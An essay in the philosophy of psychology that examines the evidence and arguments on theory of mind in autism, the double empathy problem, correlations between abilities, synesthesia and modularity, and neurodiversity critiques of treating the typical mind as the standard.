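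These findings undermine the claim that failure is unique to autism. They explain the 1985 result less well, because the autistic children in that study had better language than the children with Down syndrome, and "Where will Sally look for her marble?" contains no embedded clause. *About the Specificity of a Theory of Mind Deficit in Autism* reports a German replication with 16 autistic people, 24 people with Down syndrome and 20 typical preschoolers. It concludes that clinicians may not distinguish autism from intellectual disability accurately enough. If so, the comparison groups in such studies are less distinct than they seem.

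Another possible cause is difficulty with executive function, which includes planning, switching between tasks and holding back a response. To answer correctly about Sally, a child has to resist pointing to where the marble really is. James Russell and colleagues tested this with two boxes, one with a sweet visible through a window. To win the sweet, the child had to point to the empty box. Many autistic children kept pointing to the sweet, trial after trial. At first this seemed to be an inability to deceive an opponent, but Claire Hughes and Russell found in 1993 that the difficulty remained when there was no opponent whose thoughts the child had to consider.

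The false-photograph test does not fully answer this objection. The child must again resist pointing to the toy's present position, but the photograph isn't false. It accurately shows where the toy was when the child took the picture, while Sally's belief is about where the marble is now. A misleading signal is a closer match to a false belief. In 2005, Dermot Bowler and colleagues asked children to predict where a driverless train would go when its signal gave the wrong information. Children who did badly on this task also tended to do badly on false-belief tasks, whether or not they were autistic, and differences in verbal mental age did not explain the link. This result seriously weakens the claim that the difficulty concerns minds alone.

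### Gerrans and Stone's account

Philip Gerrans and Valerie Stone argued in 2008 that psychologists can explain all this without a theory-of-mind module. In their account, children have some simple domain-specific systems, such as those for processing faces, following a gaze and sharing attention. Between about two and four years old, they also develop general abilities, including executive function, metarepresentation and recursion (the ability to place one thought inside another, as in "she thinks that he thinks it will rain"). Theory of mind develops from the interaction of the simple systems with the general abilities. An autistic child who shares attention less with other people gets unusual information about them, so the child's general abilities have less to use in reasoning about minds.

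This account also predicts the photograph result. Children can understand photographs without having shared attention with anyone, so autistic children should find photographs easier than beliefs even if they use one general ability for both. The account can also allow for sensory differences. An infant who finds voices or faces overwhelming may look away from them, and would then learn about people through different experiences than other infants do.

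In *Modularity, Theory of Mind, and Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Adams objects that Gerrans and Stone praise developmental explanations in general but hardly use them, and instead attribute poor performance in particular experiments to a current problem with faces, gaze or attention. This criticism is fair. A child can understand the story about Sally without following anyone's gaze, so a current problem with gaze is a poor explanation for failing the test. A history of unusual social experience is more plausible, but Gerrans and Stone would have to show how it leads to that failure.

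Adams also cites the philosopher Edouard Machery's point that biological traits often develop partly protected from changes elsewhere in the body, so we should expect some similar protection in the mind. This makes it somewhat more likely that theory of mind develops separately. However, the point doesn't favor theory of mind over any other ability, and it concerns how a system develops, not what information the system uses.

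### The case from reading eyes

Adams's main evidence comes from three people with Asperger syndrome: a physics student, a computer science student, and a mathematician who had won the Fields Medal. Baron-Cohen and colleagues showed them photographs of people's eyes and asked them to choose the word that best described what each person was thinking or feeling. All three scored more than one standard deviation below the comparison group's average. Yet they did well on physical problems and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that requires planning. Their work also required them to manipulate complicated representations, so a general weakness in executive function or metarepresentation is unlikely to explain their low scores.

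Gerrans and Stone attributed the low scores to a problem with faces or gaze. Adams replies that the three could identify a person's gender from the eyes as well as anyone else. He also cites a 2006 study by Lahaie and colleagues, in which autistic adults found upside-down faces harder to match, as typical people do, and processed the eyes better than other parts of the face. In a 2007 study by Humphreys and colleagues, autistic adults could make fine comparisons between expressions.

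A defender of Gerrans and Stone could propose a narrower fault that affects only the recognition of emotion in faces. But some autistic people also struggle to identify a speaker's state of mind from a recording, even though they can judge the speaker's age. The defender would then need one faulty system for emotional faces and another for emotional voices. Adams considers it simpler to suppose that one theory-of-mind module serves both senses.

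This is a good argument against a purely visual explanation, but seeing and hearing could also share a more general system for emotion. Alexithymia, difficulty identifying one's own emotions, is more common among autistic people. Bethany Oakley and colleagues reported in 2016 that alexithymia, not autism, predicted low scores on the eyes test. Autism did make a difference on a test in which participants judged what film characters were thinking and intending. The eyes test may therefore be a poor measure of theory of mind, even if some autistic people have trouble with theory of mind on other measures.

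Scoring below average also does not show that a person lacks a mechanism. Three people can show that the ability varies separately from mathematical skill, but Adams must also show that one component is responsible. Early differences in experience could instead leave an adult with normal face perception but less practice in naming expressions. Adams is right that Gerrans and Stone did not work out such an explanation, but that does not rule it out.

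### Failed predictions

Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim*, review a wider set of problems with the idea that autistic people lack a theory of mind. They argue that the original findings have failed to replicate, and that some autistic people do well on the tests while some non-autistic people do poorly. They report that scores on different theory-of-mind tests are often unrelated to one another, or to autistic traits and social behavior.

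The weak relations between tests matter most for modularity. If one mechanism were responsible for predicting Sally's search, explaining a white lie and reading expressions, people who do badly at one should tend to do badly at the others. The weak relations suggest either that the tests depend on several abilities, which weakens the case for a unified theory-of-mind module, or that they measure one ability badly, in which case they cannot provide good evidence for such a module.

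Researchers have started to act on these concerns. The Transmitter's *Theory of mind*, a collection of articles, includes a call to stop using the eyes test and an interview about a standard vocabulary proposed by François Quesque and 44 other experts. The dispute is partly about what makes a test valid. According to *Points of contention in measure evaluation*, some researchers look at whether scores behave as a theory predicts, and others at whether the test's content represents the ability.

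The connection with social behavior is less decisive. *Is there really no Theory of Mind deficit in autism?*, a series of blog posts critical of Gernsbacher and Yergeau, points to executive function as a complicating factor. For instance, someone may understand what a colleague thinks but be unable to use that understanding quickly enough in a noisy meeting. A valid test of theory of mind could then only weakly predict how well the person's meetings go.

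Another critique, *Autism and Theory of Mind*, distinguishes the strong claim that autistic people lack a discrete brain module from the "less problematic" claim that they have difficulty with theory-of-mind tasks. The distinction is useful because Gernsbacher and Yergeau's evidence seriously undermines the first claim but only partly undermines the second. If 45% of an autistic group and 10% of a comparison group fail a test, the groups differ, but not all the autistic people lack the ability.

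### The charge of pseudoscience

The philosopher Travis LaCroix goes further and calls the research pseudoscientific. The version of *Autism and the Pseudoscience of Mind* that *Psychological Inquiry* accepted for publication in 2026 concentrates on the weaker claim that autistic people often have difficulty with theory of mind. It draws on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who called a research program "degenerating" when its supporters keep adjusting it to account for failures but predict nothing new. LaCroix thinks this describes the response to autistic people who pass the tests. Researchers devised harder tests or suggested that those who passed were compensating, which made it unclear what result could count against the hypothesis.

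Baron-Cohen, Leslie, Frith and 13 other researchers responded in *Do autistic people have degrees of disability in 'theory of mind'?*. They argue that LaCroix ignores a "staggering number" of meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, and that these meta-analyses agree. They conclude that autistic people, on average, have degrees of disability in theory of mind.

This is strong evidence against the view that the group difference comes from chance results in a few experiments. It does less to answer LaCroix's other question, whether the tests measure theory of mind at all. Combining a hundred studies reduces chance errors, but if good language or familiarity with non-autistic expressions raises scores on all the tests, the combined result will have the same bias. Agreement between tests with different weaknesses would be better evidence than repeated results from one test.

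The charge of pseudoscience still seems excessive. The hypothesis led to a risky prediction about photographs, and critics have found results that count against its strongest form. Lakatos himself allowed that scientists could reasonably stay with a degenerating program, since it might recover. *Why Does the Theory-of-Mind Paradigm of Autism Persist?* (Malinowska, Petrolini and Serpico, 2026) supports LaCroix and suggests three reasons for the program's survival: the evidence fits more than one theory, researchers work in networks that favor established ideas, and everyone benefits from using the same standard tests. But these conditions could help a correct theory survive as easily as a mistaken one.

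Leslie and Baron-Cohen, who originally proposed the module, also concede a good deal in the reply, which they co-wrote. "Degrees of disability" on average do not require a module, because many separate influences, including attention, language and social experience, could add up to the same difference between groups.

### The double empathy problem

Most tests of theory of mind measure how well autistic people understand characters and faces that non-autistic researchers chose. The autistic sociologist Damian Milton argued in 2012 that autistic and non-autistic people find each other hard to understand because they have different experiences and ways of communicating. He called this the double empathy problem. If psychologists treat the non-autistic person's understanding as the standard, they overlook non-autistic people's difficulty understanding autistic people.

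There is good evidence that non-autistic people also have difficulty understanding autistic people. Crompton, Ropar and colleagues, in *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective*, cite studies in which non-autistic people struggled to identify autistic people's facial expressions and mental states, and overestimated how self-centered autistic people are. Autistic and non-autistic people move somewhat differently, and observers predict the actions of people in their own group more accurately, which may partly explain these difficulties.

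CRAE's *The theory of mind hypothesis of autism* connects this with the Mind-space framework. To guess what someone will do, it helps to know what kind of person they are, such as whether they are trusting, reckless or forgetful. People know most about minds like those they have already met. Autistic people mostly meet non-autistic people, but might still misjudge them because their minds are different from their own. Non-autistic people might misjudge autistic people for the same reason, and also because they have less practice with them.

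Lucy Livingston and colleagues argued in 2024 that supporters of Milton's idea define it too loosely to test. But it does make at least one reasonably clear prediction. If the trouble comes from a mismatch between autistic and non-autistic people, mixed pairs should communicate worst, and two autistic people should do about as well as two non-autistic people. If autistic people simply communicate badly, pairs of autistic people should do worst instead.

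### Passing information along a chain

Crompton and colleagues tested this with a version of the game "Telephone." They divided 72 adults into nine chains of eight. Three chains were entirely autistic, three were entirely non-autistic, and three alternated between autistic and non-autistic people. The first person in each chain heard a 30-detail story about a bear's surreal adventure and retold it to the second, who retold it to the third, and so on. Averaged over all positions, people passed on 12.96 details in autistic chains, 12.40 in non-autistic chains, and 8.92 in mixed chains. People in mixed chains also reported less rapport than people in non-autistic chains.

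These results match Milton's prediction closely, but each person can pass on only what they have heard, so one forgetful person near the start of a chain lowers every later score. The main analysis nevertheless treated the 72 scores as independent, although there were only three chains of each type. The paper says the mixed chains lost detail faster, but its regression implies that they started about six details lower and then lost about 1.6 details per person, compared with 2.2 in non-autistic chains. All three mixed chains began with a non-autistic person, who may have remembered less or simplified the story for an autistic listener. When the researchers measured only the share of details that survived from the first person's retelling, the mixed chains still did worst, with 52% against 59% and 64%.

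Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, repeated the experiment with 311 adults at three sites in Britain and the United States. They used chains of six, added a factual passage, told only some participants who was autistic, and allowed for differences between chains in their analysis. Autistic and non-autistic chains again showed no overall difference, but this time the mixed chains did no worse than the others. The data favored a model with no effect of chain type by a factor of about 8 for the story and 125 for the factual passage. Autistic chains lost details of the story slightly faster than non-autistic ones, but the researchers had not predicted this effect and it only just reached significance (*p* = 0.042).

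Rapport did not follow the predicted pattern either. On a 500-point scale, people who passed on information in non-autistic chains reported about 33 points more rapport than those in autistic chains and 36 more than those in mixed chains, so autistic and mixed chains barely differed. Listeners reported about 20 points more rapport when they knew whether their partner was autistic.

Wilks, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment*, also found no difference when 310 adults showed one another how to twist a puzzle toy into the shape of a dog. The samples are so similar that most participants were probably the same people, so this isn't an independent confirmation.

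The researchers suggest that the larger sample was more varied, and that differences in age, gender or background may have hidden an effect of mismatch. That is possible, but the simpler explanation is that a few unusual chains produced the original difference. The University of Edinburgh's *Study sheds light on how autistic people communicate* (2025) presents the finding as evidence that autistic and non-autistic people communicate differently but equally successfully. That is accurate for this task, but it leaves out that the mixed chains did no worse, which counts against the double empathy account. The participants had above-average IQs and spoke fluently, so the result may not apply to autistic people who have intellectual disabilities or don't speak.

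These experiments are much more relevant to whether "deficit" is the right word than to modularity. They are good evidence against the view that autistic people are generally poor at sharing information. But the researchers deliberately left social content out of the story about the bear, and people can retell it, or demonstrate a toy, without working out what anyone falsely believes. Someone with an atypical theory-of-mind mechanism could therefore do both well.

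A more relevant experiment would ask autistic and non-autistic people to infer the beliefs and intentions of people from both groups. If autistic people understood each other as well as non-autistic people understood each other, it would be hard to argue that autistic people lack a mechanism for representing minds. Both groups might have such a mechanism but differ in their experience of the people they are trying to understand.

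## Correlated abilities, synesthesia and individual differences

John Carroll, in his 1985 commentary on Fodor, complained that Fodor raises the problem of individual differences in the book and then sets it aside. Fodor opened the book with a quotation from Charles Spearman, the psychologist who began the study of how people's abilities vary together. He also discussed what Spearman called the "problem of correlation," the question of how well a faculty works depending on the subject a person applies it to, but he dropped the matter three pages later and never returned to it.

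Carroll added that Fodor never gave an explicit method for counting faculties. He suggested that narrow abilities, such as verbal and spatial ability, might reflect modules, and that broad ones, such as general reasoning, might reflect Fodor's central systems. Carroll did not want to push this analogy too far, and it is loose because performance on tests such as vocabulary depends on years of reading and conversation as well as on any language module.

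### The positive manifold

Suppose that five people take a vocabulary test and a puzzle test. Their average scores are 6 and 5.

| Person | Vocabulary | Puzzles | Vocabulary minus average | Puzzles minus average | Product of the differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 3 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carla | 6 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Dev | 7 | 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Emma | 8 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

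The products add up to 5. To get the correlation, *r*, we divide this by the square root of 10 × 10, where each 10 is the sum of the squared differences for one test. The result is 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rise together in perfect proportion, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they show no tendency to rise together. In this group, people who do well on one test tend to do well on the other, although Dev has a good vocabulary and is below average at puzzles.

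Spearman noticed this tendency in children's school grades. Psychologists have since found it in many populations and on very different tests, and call it the positive manifold. Spearman explained it by a single general factor, *g*. According to *A Modular Mind?* (2012), one factor accounts for about 40% of the variation in people's scores, and some studies of mice give figures between 23 and 44%. If the mouse results are sound, schooling and language can't be the whole explanation.

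Most researchers accept *g* as a description of the correlations but disagree about what it is. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g and Correlations* (2021) notes that Spearman thought of it as mental energy, while a later account explains it by mental speed. It might also be only a statistical summary, with no single thing in the brain corresponding to it.

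### The problem for independent modules

Rabaglia and Marcus (2010), in *Neural reuse and human individual differences*, used the positive manifold to support Anderson's theory that the brain reuses its circuits. A year later, with Sean Lane, they considered the challenge it poses to a strongly modular mind. The challenge runs as follows:

1. If each ability depends on its own module, and the modules vary independently, then the quality of a person's language module gives no clue to the quality of their module for spatial reasoning.
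2. Scores on tests of the two abilities should therefore not correlate.
3. They do correlate, as do scores on most other pairs of mental tests.
4. So either the abilities don't each have their own module, or the modules don't vary independently.

Correlations between abilities don't show whether the mind has separate modules. Modules could be separate and still vary together, just as people with long arms tend to have long legs. Rabaglia, Marcus and Lane combined a meta-analysis of which brain areas different tasks use with a computer simulation, and concluded that the correlations come largely from overlap between those areas. They did not conclude that the mind has no modules.

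Scores on two tests can correlate because the tests use some of the same brain parts, even if none of those parts is a general intelligence. Suppose that a vocabulary test uses parts A, B, C and D, and a puzzle test uses C, D, E and F. A person's score on each test is the sum of the quality of its four parts, and the quality of each part varies independently with a variance of 1. Each score then has a variance of 4. Because the tests share two parts, the scores have a covariance of 2 and a correlation of 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made essentially this point against Spearman in 1916.

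The 2011 simulation measured overlap in Brodmann areas, which are large divisions of the cortex. Two tasks can activate the same area while using different tissue within it, as Fedorenko and her colleagues found in Broca's area. So the simulation is good evidence that shared parts could produce the positive manifold, but weaker evidence that tasks actually share them. Kristóf Kovács and Andrew Conway proposed a more specific version in 2016, in which the shared parts are mainly the processes that control attention.

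### Mutual support and broad genetic effects

Abilities might also correlate because they help one another to grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations and so learn to reason better, and a child who reasons well can work out what more new words mean. Han van der Maas and colleagues gave this idea a mathematical form in 2006. In a simplified version with two abilities, let *K*₁ and *K*₂ be the levels that each would reach alone, and let *M* be the help that each gets from the other. The final levels are

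*x*₁ = *K*₁ + *Mx*₂ and *x*₂ = *K*₂ + *Mx*₁.

Solving these gives *x*₁ = (*K*₁ + *MK*₂) ÷ (1 − *M*²), and the same for *x*₂ with the *K*s exchanged. Each final level therefore depends on both starting limits. If the limits are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the final levels correlate at 2*M* ÷ (1 + *M*²). When *M* is 0.25, so that each point of one ability adds a quarter of a point to the other, the correlation is about 0.47.

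In 2017, Rogier Kievit and colleagues twice tested 785 people aged 14 to 25, about a year and a half apart. Those who began with better reasoning gained more vocabulary, and those who began with more vocabulary gained more in reasoning. Mutual support predicts this pattern, although a third influence, such as a good school, could have helped with both.

The remaining explanation is that genes have broad effects. Thomas, Purser and Richardson, in *Modularity and Developmental Disorders*, explain that most conditions such as dyslexia come from many common gene variants, each of which adds a little to the risk. In their illustration, someone who inherits 100 variants that each add 0.5% has a 50% chance of developing the condition. The same variant may raise the risk of more than one condition, and researchers have reported one that does so for both autism and specific language impairment. A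 variant that slightly affects how neurons signal throughout the brain could make many modules a little better or worse at once without connecting them.

Thomas and colleagues point out that broad genetic effects make selective difficulties harder to explain. Writing is too recent for evolution to have produced genes specifically for reading, yet dyslexia runs in families. The genes involved must do something else, so a theory has to explain why they don't also impair other abilities.

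The correlations between abilities may also change over time. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (2025) compares this to a decathlete who starts to specialize in one event, whose results in that event then predict the others less well. If modern life rewards specialists, abilities should correlate less in later generations. The evidence is tentative. In *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (2024), Austrian samples from 2005 to 2018 showed a downward trend that was not statistically significant. A separate comparison of samples from 2007 and 2024 did find a significant decline, but the researchers had deliberately selected the second sample, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A real decline over so few years would be too fast for genetic change and would suggest that the way people learn contributes to the correlations.

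### What Fodor's theory can accept

The positive manifold is a smaller problem for Fodor than for someone who divides the whole mind into independent modules. Vocabulary tests, arithmetic problems and puzzles all require a good deal of thought, which Fodor assigned to central systems, so he would expect scores on them to correlate. Defenders of massive modularity need a further explanation, though they too can appeal to parts that modules share or to genes that affect many modules.

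Fodor can accept all three explanations for central systems. For input systems, broad genetic effects are the easiest to accept, because they concern how well the systems are built and not what information they use. Mutual support is compatible with encapsulation if it works slowly, as a child grows, but it fits badly with the idea that each system follows its own inborn plan. Shared parts are the hardest to accept, because they conflict with both dedicated circuits and Gall's idea, which Fodor kept, that vertical faculties do not compete for shared resources.

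A fairer test of Fodor's theory would compare people on abilities that he assigned to input systems. Jeremy Wilmer and colleagues did this with face recognition in 2010. The scores of identical twins correlated at 0.70 and those of fraternal twins at 0.29, which suggests a strong genetic influence. But face recognition correlated at only 0.17 with memory for words. The ability therefore seems to vary largely independently, as one would expect of a module, and some of the genes that influence it may have fairly specific effects.

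Even a higher correlation would not have settled the question. Kenneth Forster, another commentator on Fodor, pointed out that experimenters can test input systems only through central ones. A person who has recognized a face or a word still has to decide which button to press, so scores on two perceptual tests may correlate because people differ in how carefully or quickly they decide.

### Brain regions and learning difficulties

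If a learning difficulty comes from one faulty module, and modules have their own brain tissue, children with the same difficulty should tend to have differences in the same brain region. Siugzdaite, Bathelt and colleagues (2020), in *Transdiagnostic Brain Mapping in Developmental Disorders*, looked for this pattern in 479 children and adolescents aged 5 to 18, including 337 who had joined the study because of learning problems. The researchers ignored diagnoses and used machine learning to group the children by their results on cognitive tests. They then grouped the children again by the structure of their cortex and compared the two sets of groups.

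Brain structure predicted the children's cognitive profiles to some extent, but no region corresponded to a particular difficulty. Children could have different problems despite similar brain structure, or similar problems even when their brain structure differed.

The researchers next used scans of white matter, which connects distant parts of the brain, to map each child's brain network. They simulated damage to its hubs, the regions with the most connections, and calculated how much less efficient the network became. Efficiency fell sharply in children with selective difficulties or none, which shows that their networks relied on well-connected hubs. The children with the most severe and widespread difficulties had poorly connected hubs, so the simulated damage reduced efficiency less.

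These findings are strong evidence against a simple mapping from brain regions to learning difficulties, but weaker evidence against Fodor's theory, because he did not expect thought to map onto specific regions. The scans measured anatomy, so they could also have missed small specialized areas whose position varies from child to child. The findings also do not show whether poor connections cause learning difficulties or partly result from them.

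Later work on psychiatric and developmental conditions has also found overlap. *Coordinated cortical thickness alterations across six neurodevelopmental and psychiatric disorders* (2022) describes large studies that found differences in the thickness of the same cortical regions across several diagnoses, partly associated with shared genes. This fits the idea that genes have broad effects, but it doesn't rule out differences specific to each diagnosis.

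### Synesthesia

In synesthesia, one kind of stimulus regularly produces an experience of another kind. Someone may see a color whenever they hear a certain word, or see a printed 4 as blue although the ink is black. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Synesthesia* gives frequency estimates ranging from 1 in 25,000 people to 1 in 20.

Most of the debate about modules concerns people who see colors when they hear words. Baron-Cohen, Harrison and colleagues (1993), in *Coloured speech perception*, read 130 words, phrases and letters to nine people who reported this form of synesthesia. When they repeated the list without warning more than a year later, 92.3% of the answers were the same. Nine other people chose a color for each item and were told they would be retested a week later, but only 37.6% of their answers matched. In all nine people with synesthesia, the colors depended on spelling,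 so "phone" might have the same color as "pen" rather than "fan," even though "phone" and "fan" start with the same sound.

Baron-Cohen and his colleagues suggested that synesthesia is a breakdown of modularity, in which information crosses a barrier between the systems for speech and color. The philosopher Gabriel Segal argued in 1997 that synesthesia might instead involve an extra module that takes in letters and produces colors. In *Cognitive Modules, Synaesthesia and the Constitution of Psychological Natural Kinds*, Gray (2001) compares the two proposals using Fodor's nine marks of modularity.

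Segal's proposal fits most of Fodor's nine marks of a module. The colors appear automatically, people can't tell how their mind produces them, and the output is simply a color. Synesthesia also runs in families, and brain scans show extra activity in areas that help process vision. But Gray shows that a leak between two ordinary modules would explain the same facts, since a leak could also be automatic, hidden from awareness and heritable. If this breakdown account is right, having most of the nine marks is not enough to make something a module.

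Supporters of the breakdown account disagree about how the barrier fails. Daphne Maurer proposed that all infants have something like synesthesia because their senses are linked by many connections, most of which later disappear. On this view, some people never form the barrier. Others think everyone keeps the connections but something normally inhibits them. Roi Cohen Kadosh and colleagues supported this second view in 2009 by giving people a hypnotic suggestion to see digits in color. Several behaved like people with synesthesia, even though their brains had no time to grow new connections. But they may only have acted as if they saw colors.

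The Autism Research Centre's *Synaesthesia and autism* reports that synesthesia is more common in autistic people and suggests that extra connections contribute to both. The title of one of the centre's papers limits the finding to autistic people with "prodigious talent," so the link may not apply to autism in general.

### Encapsulation in synesthesia

Someone whose synesthesia gives letters colors still sees those colors when they know the ink is black. One person told the neurologist Richard Cytowic that they saw the real color of the ink as well. Similarly, the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Synesthesia of this kind therefore leaves the boundary between thought and perception intact.

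The boundary between speech and color is less clear. A module can take another system's output as input and remain encapsulated, as long as it doesn't search that system for information while it works. *Colored-speech synaesthesia is triggered by multisensory, not unisensory, perception* (2009) suggests that the color system receives the speech system's finished output. Its nine participants watched videos that produced the McGurk effect, in which lip movements change the word people hear. The colors they saw matched the word they perceived, not the recorded sound. People who see both the ink and the extra color also still process the ink correctly. Both findings suggest an unusual connection between two otherwise normal systems.

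In some people with synesthesia, the color of a symbol depends on its meaning. A shape that could be either "B" or "13" may have one color between "A" and "C" and another between "12" and "14." A letter-recognition system might use the neighboring symbols without drawing on the person's beliefs. In 2000, the psychologist Mike Dixon and colleagues reported a case that is harder to explain this way. They showed someone "4 + 3" and then a patch of color, and the person named the color more slowly when it differed from the one they associated with 7. No 7 had appeared, so working out or remembering the sum must have triggered the association.

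*Synaesthesia and Encapsulation* (2022) argues that synesthesia involves partial failures of encapsulation of three kinds: within one sense, between senses, and from thought to perception. It distinguishes projectors, who see the synesthetic color out in the world, from associators, who experience it in the mind's eye. The distinction matters for the third kind. If thinking of 7 only calls up an image of yellow, this is no more a problem for Fodor than imagining a banana is. It would be a counterexample if the thought changed how a patch in front of the person looked.

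Naming times can't show whether synesthetic colors are perceptual. In 2009, Beat Meier and Nicolas Rothen trained people without synesthesia to associate letters or digits with colors, and the trainees also became slower at naming conflicting colors. Better evidence that the colors can be perceptual comes from a woman known as C, who had trouble finding a digit when the background matched the color she saw it in. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people given hypnotic suggestions behaved similarly on this kind of test.

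Synesthesia is good evidence that separate perceptual systems can have unusual connections in some people, but weak evidence that beliefs can influence perception.

### Domain specificity and function

Whether synesthesia violates domain specificity depends on the measure used. If a color system responds to letters, it is less domain-specific by Carruthers's measure, because more kinds of input can activate it. By Fodor's measure it may be no less domain-specific, because its only outputs are still colors.

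Gray raises a problem for the breakdown account. If each module performs its own kind of computation, as Fodor thought, a color module should be unable to use information about letters, so a leak of that information should produce no color. Gray suggests that a module's connections, rather than its computations, may restrict it to its own subject. This fits Margolis and Laurence's view that a mechanism can be domain-specific because of its position in the mind.

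Segal's extra module would have a narrow range of inputs and outputs, but it is hard to say what question it answers, since one person's A is red, another's is green, and neither is correct. The pairings of letters and colors may also come from chance experiences. In 2013, Nathan Witthoft and Jonathan Winawer described 11 people whose letter colors closely matched those of a set of toy magnets, which most of them remembered owning as children. A tendency toward synesthesia could be innate even if the particular colors are learned.

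Gray thinks that we can tell whether synesthesia is a breakdown or an extra module only by considering biological function. On this view, the mechanism behind synesthesia is a module only if it helps, or has helped, people survive and reproduce. Gray sees no such benefit, since the colors give no true information about the world, and takes the rarity of synesthesia as further evidence. This evidence is weaker if 1 in 20 people have it. People with synesthesia also do better on memory tests when the colors can help them, though nobody has shown that this affects survival.

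Baron-Cohen faced the opposite problem, because a breakdown should cause harm and synesthesia usually causes none. He pointed to a woman who saw colors when she heard sounds and heard sounds when she saw colors, which was disruptive. Gray replies that the breakdown account doesn't need such cases, because a connection with no function can be a harmless accident rather than a malfunction.

Gray would add biological function to Fodor's list as a tenth mark, which would separate modules from accidental connections. But a strict version of this requirement would also exclude a learned system for reading, however fast, automatic and encapsulated it became, because natural selection did not shape it.

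## The typical mind as a standard

Gray's requirement separates an unusual module from a breakdown by asking what a mechanism is for. Psychologists face a similar choice when they study autism, dyslexia or Williams syndrome, and they usually make it by comparing people who have the condition with people who don't. Such comparisons often run together four claims:

1. Most people's minds have the same basic architecture.
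2. This architecture is the design of the human species.
3. A mind that departs from the design is defective.
4. Atypical minds matter to science mainly as evidence about typical ones.

Each claim needs its own support. For example, most people's hearts lie toward the left, as part of the human body's inherited plan. But about one person in 10,000 has the heart on the right and the other internal organs mirrored, often with no ill effects, so a departure from the plan isn't always a defect. When mirrored organs do cause trouble, doctors study them to help the people who have them, not just to learn about ordinary hearts.

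### From common to defective

An architecture can be common without having been designed by natural selection, as the example of reading shows. Selection can also maintain several designs within one species. Brigandt, in *Human Cognitive Diversity*, gives the example of sunfish, whose males come in three types that behave differently.

Brigandt blames some of the confusion on the word "innate." The philosopher Paul Griffiths pointed out that calling a trait innate can mean that everyone has it, that natural selection favored it, or that it develops in the same way whatever the surroundings. Traits often have only some of these properties. The ability to learn, for instance, is an adaptation, but it makes behavior depend more on the surroundings. Even if natural selection gave people a system for recognizing faces, children might not all develop it in the same way.

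The philosopher Philippa Foot held that the needs of a species determine how its members should be, so an oak without sturdy roots is defective. She counted the ability to hear the differences between speech sounds as a human need. But deaf people who sign have languages as complex as spoken ones.

Brigandt therefore adopts a distinction that Ron Amundson, another philosopher, used against the idea of normal function. The level of a function is how well someone performs it, and the mode is how they do it. In the 1940s, a biologist studied a goat that was born without front legs and had learned to walk on its hind legs. Its spine had grown into an S shape, as in humans and kangaroos. The goat could walk, although its mode of walking was very unusual.

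Insisting that people function in the usual way can even make them function less well. In the 1960s, some Canadian rehabilitation programs did not let children affected by the drug thalidomide use wheelchairs. Instead, staff strapped the children to platforms that loosely resembled legs, on which they could teeter forward slowly and with great effort.

Amundson's distinction is a good defense of unusual methods that work, but it doesn't help when the level of performance is also lower. For example, adults with Williams syndrome construct patterns about as well as five-year-olds, so they differ in more than their method.

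### What Fodor's theory needs

Fodor's account of perception depends very little on the assumption that minds are alike. One person's visual system could be encapsulated even if everyone else's worked differently. Fodor needs a shared architecture only to generalize from the participants in an experiment to people in general or, as neuropsychologists do, from injured minds to normal ones. He also believed that the architecture is the species' design, a fixed human nature, but this belief comes from his nativism, not his account of perception.

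The claim that atypical minds are defective came mainly from clinical applications of Fodor's theory, such as Pinker's account of language impairment and the early accounts of autism. The theory itself does not require this claim. One of its nine marks of a module is that it can break down, but when an adult loses the ability to recognize faces after a stroke, the loss is judged against what that person could do before. A psychologist who attributes a child's dyslexia to a faulty component, by contrast, is comparing the child with other children, and has to assume that they show how this child's mind should have developed.

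The idea that atypical minds matter mainly as evidence about typical ones also comes from clinical research, in which cognitive neuropsychologists studied people with brain injuries to learn how normal thinking works. Fodor contributed to this idea by leaving individual differences aside. That is reasonable for one researcher with one question, but if a whole field does the same, researchers will learn how atypical minds work only where they differ from typical ones.

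### The neurodiversity criticism

Neurodiversity is the variation in how human minds work. The neurodiversity movement grew out of autistic people's activism in the 1990s, and its supporters hold that conditions such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia are part of this variation, not diseases. In *From Puzzle to Progress*, Manalili, Pearson and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to cognitive science. They argue that researchers have treated neurotypical minds, those that work in the most common way, as a norm that other minds fail to meet. They also find the field inconsistent because it values synesthesia and cultural differences as examples of diversity but studies autism, ADHD and dyslexia mainly as impairments.

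Manalili and colleagues trace this partly to how cognitive scientists build theories. Many look for the rules that govern thinking, and some assume these rules are close to optimal, either because evolution favored them or because they match what an ideally rational person would do. Anyone who follows different rules then seems to be making mistakes.

Treating the typical mind as the standard affects which questions researchers ask. If they think of autism as a weakness in theory of mind, they will measure how weak it is and may never ask what autistic people do instead. Studies that start from autistic people's own accounts have had different priorities and have led to, for example, a questionnaire about monotropism, a tendency to concentrate attention on a few interests at a time.

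Treating the typical mind as the standard also affects the data. Manalili and colleagues report that researchers adapt tasks for people from other cultures but ignore requests to do the same for neurodivergent people. Many neurodivergent people have no diagnosis, so a group that researchers describe as neurotypical may include some of them. The standard can also bias interpretation. In 2011, the autism researcher Laurent Mottron complained that scientists described autistic people's cortex as deficient whether it was thicker or thinner than expected.

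Sylvan and Field (2025) similarly argue in *Neurodiversity and attentional normativity* that standards of good attention often concern features that merely accompany good thinking in neurotypical people. For example, a teacher might take eye contact as a sign that a student is listening, although some students may listen better when they look away.

### Different amounts and different methods

Manalili and colleagues recommend that researchers test whether a condition involves a deficit instead of assuming that it does, check that their tasks are fair to people who think differently, and support research led by neurodivergent people. For statistical analysis, they propose distinguishing diversity as separation, in which people have more or less of the same thing, from diversity as variety, in which people do different things. Researchers who add autism to a statistical model as a predictor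 of theory-of-mind scores are treating autism as separation. To study variety, they would have to find out how each person arrives at an answer.

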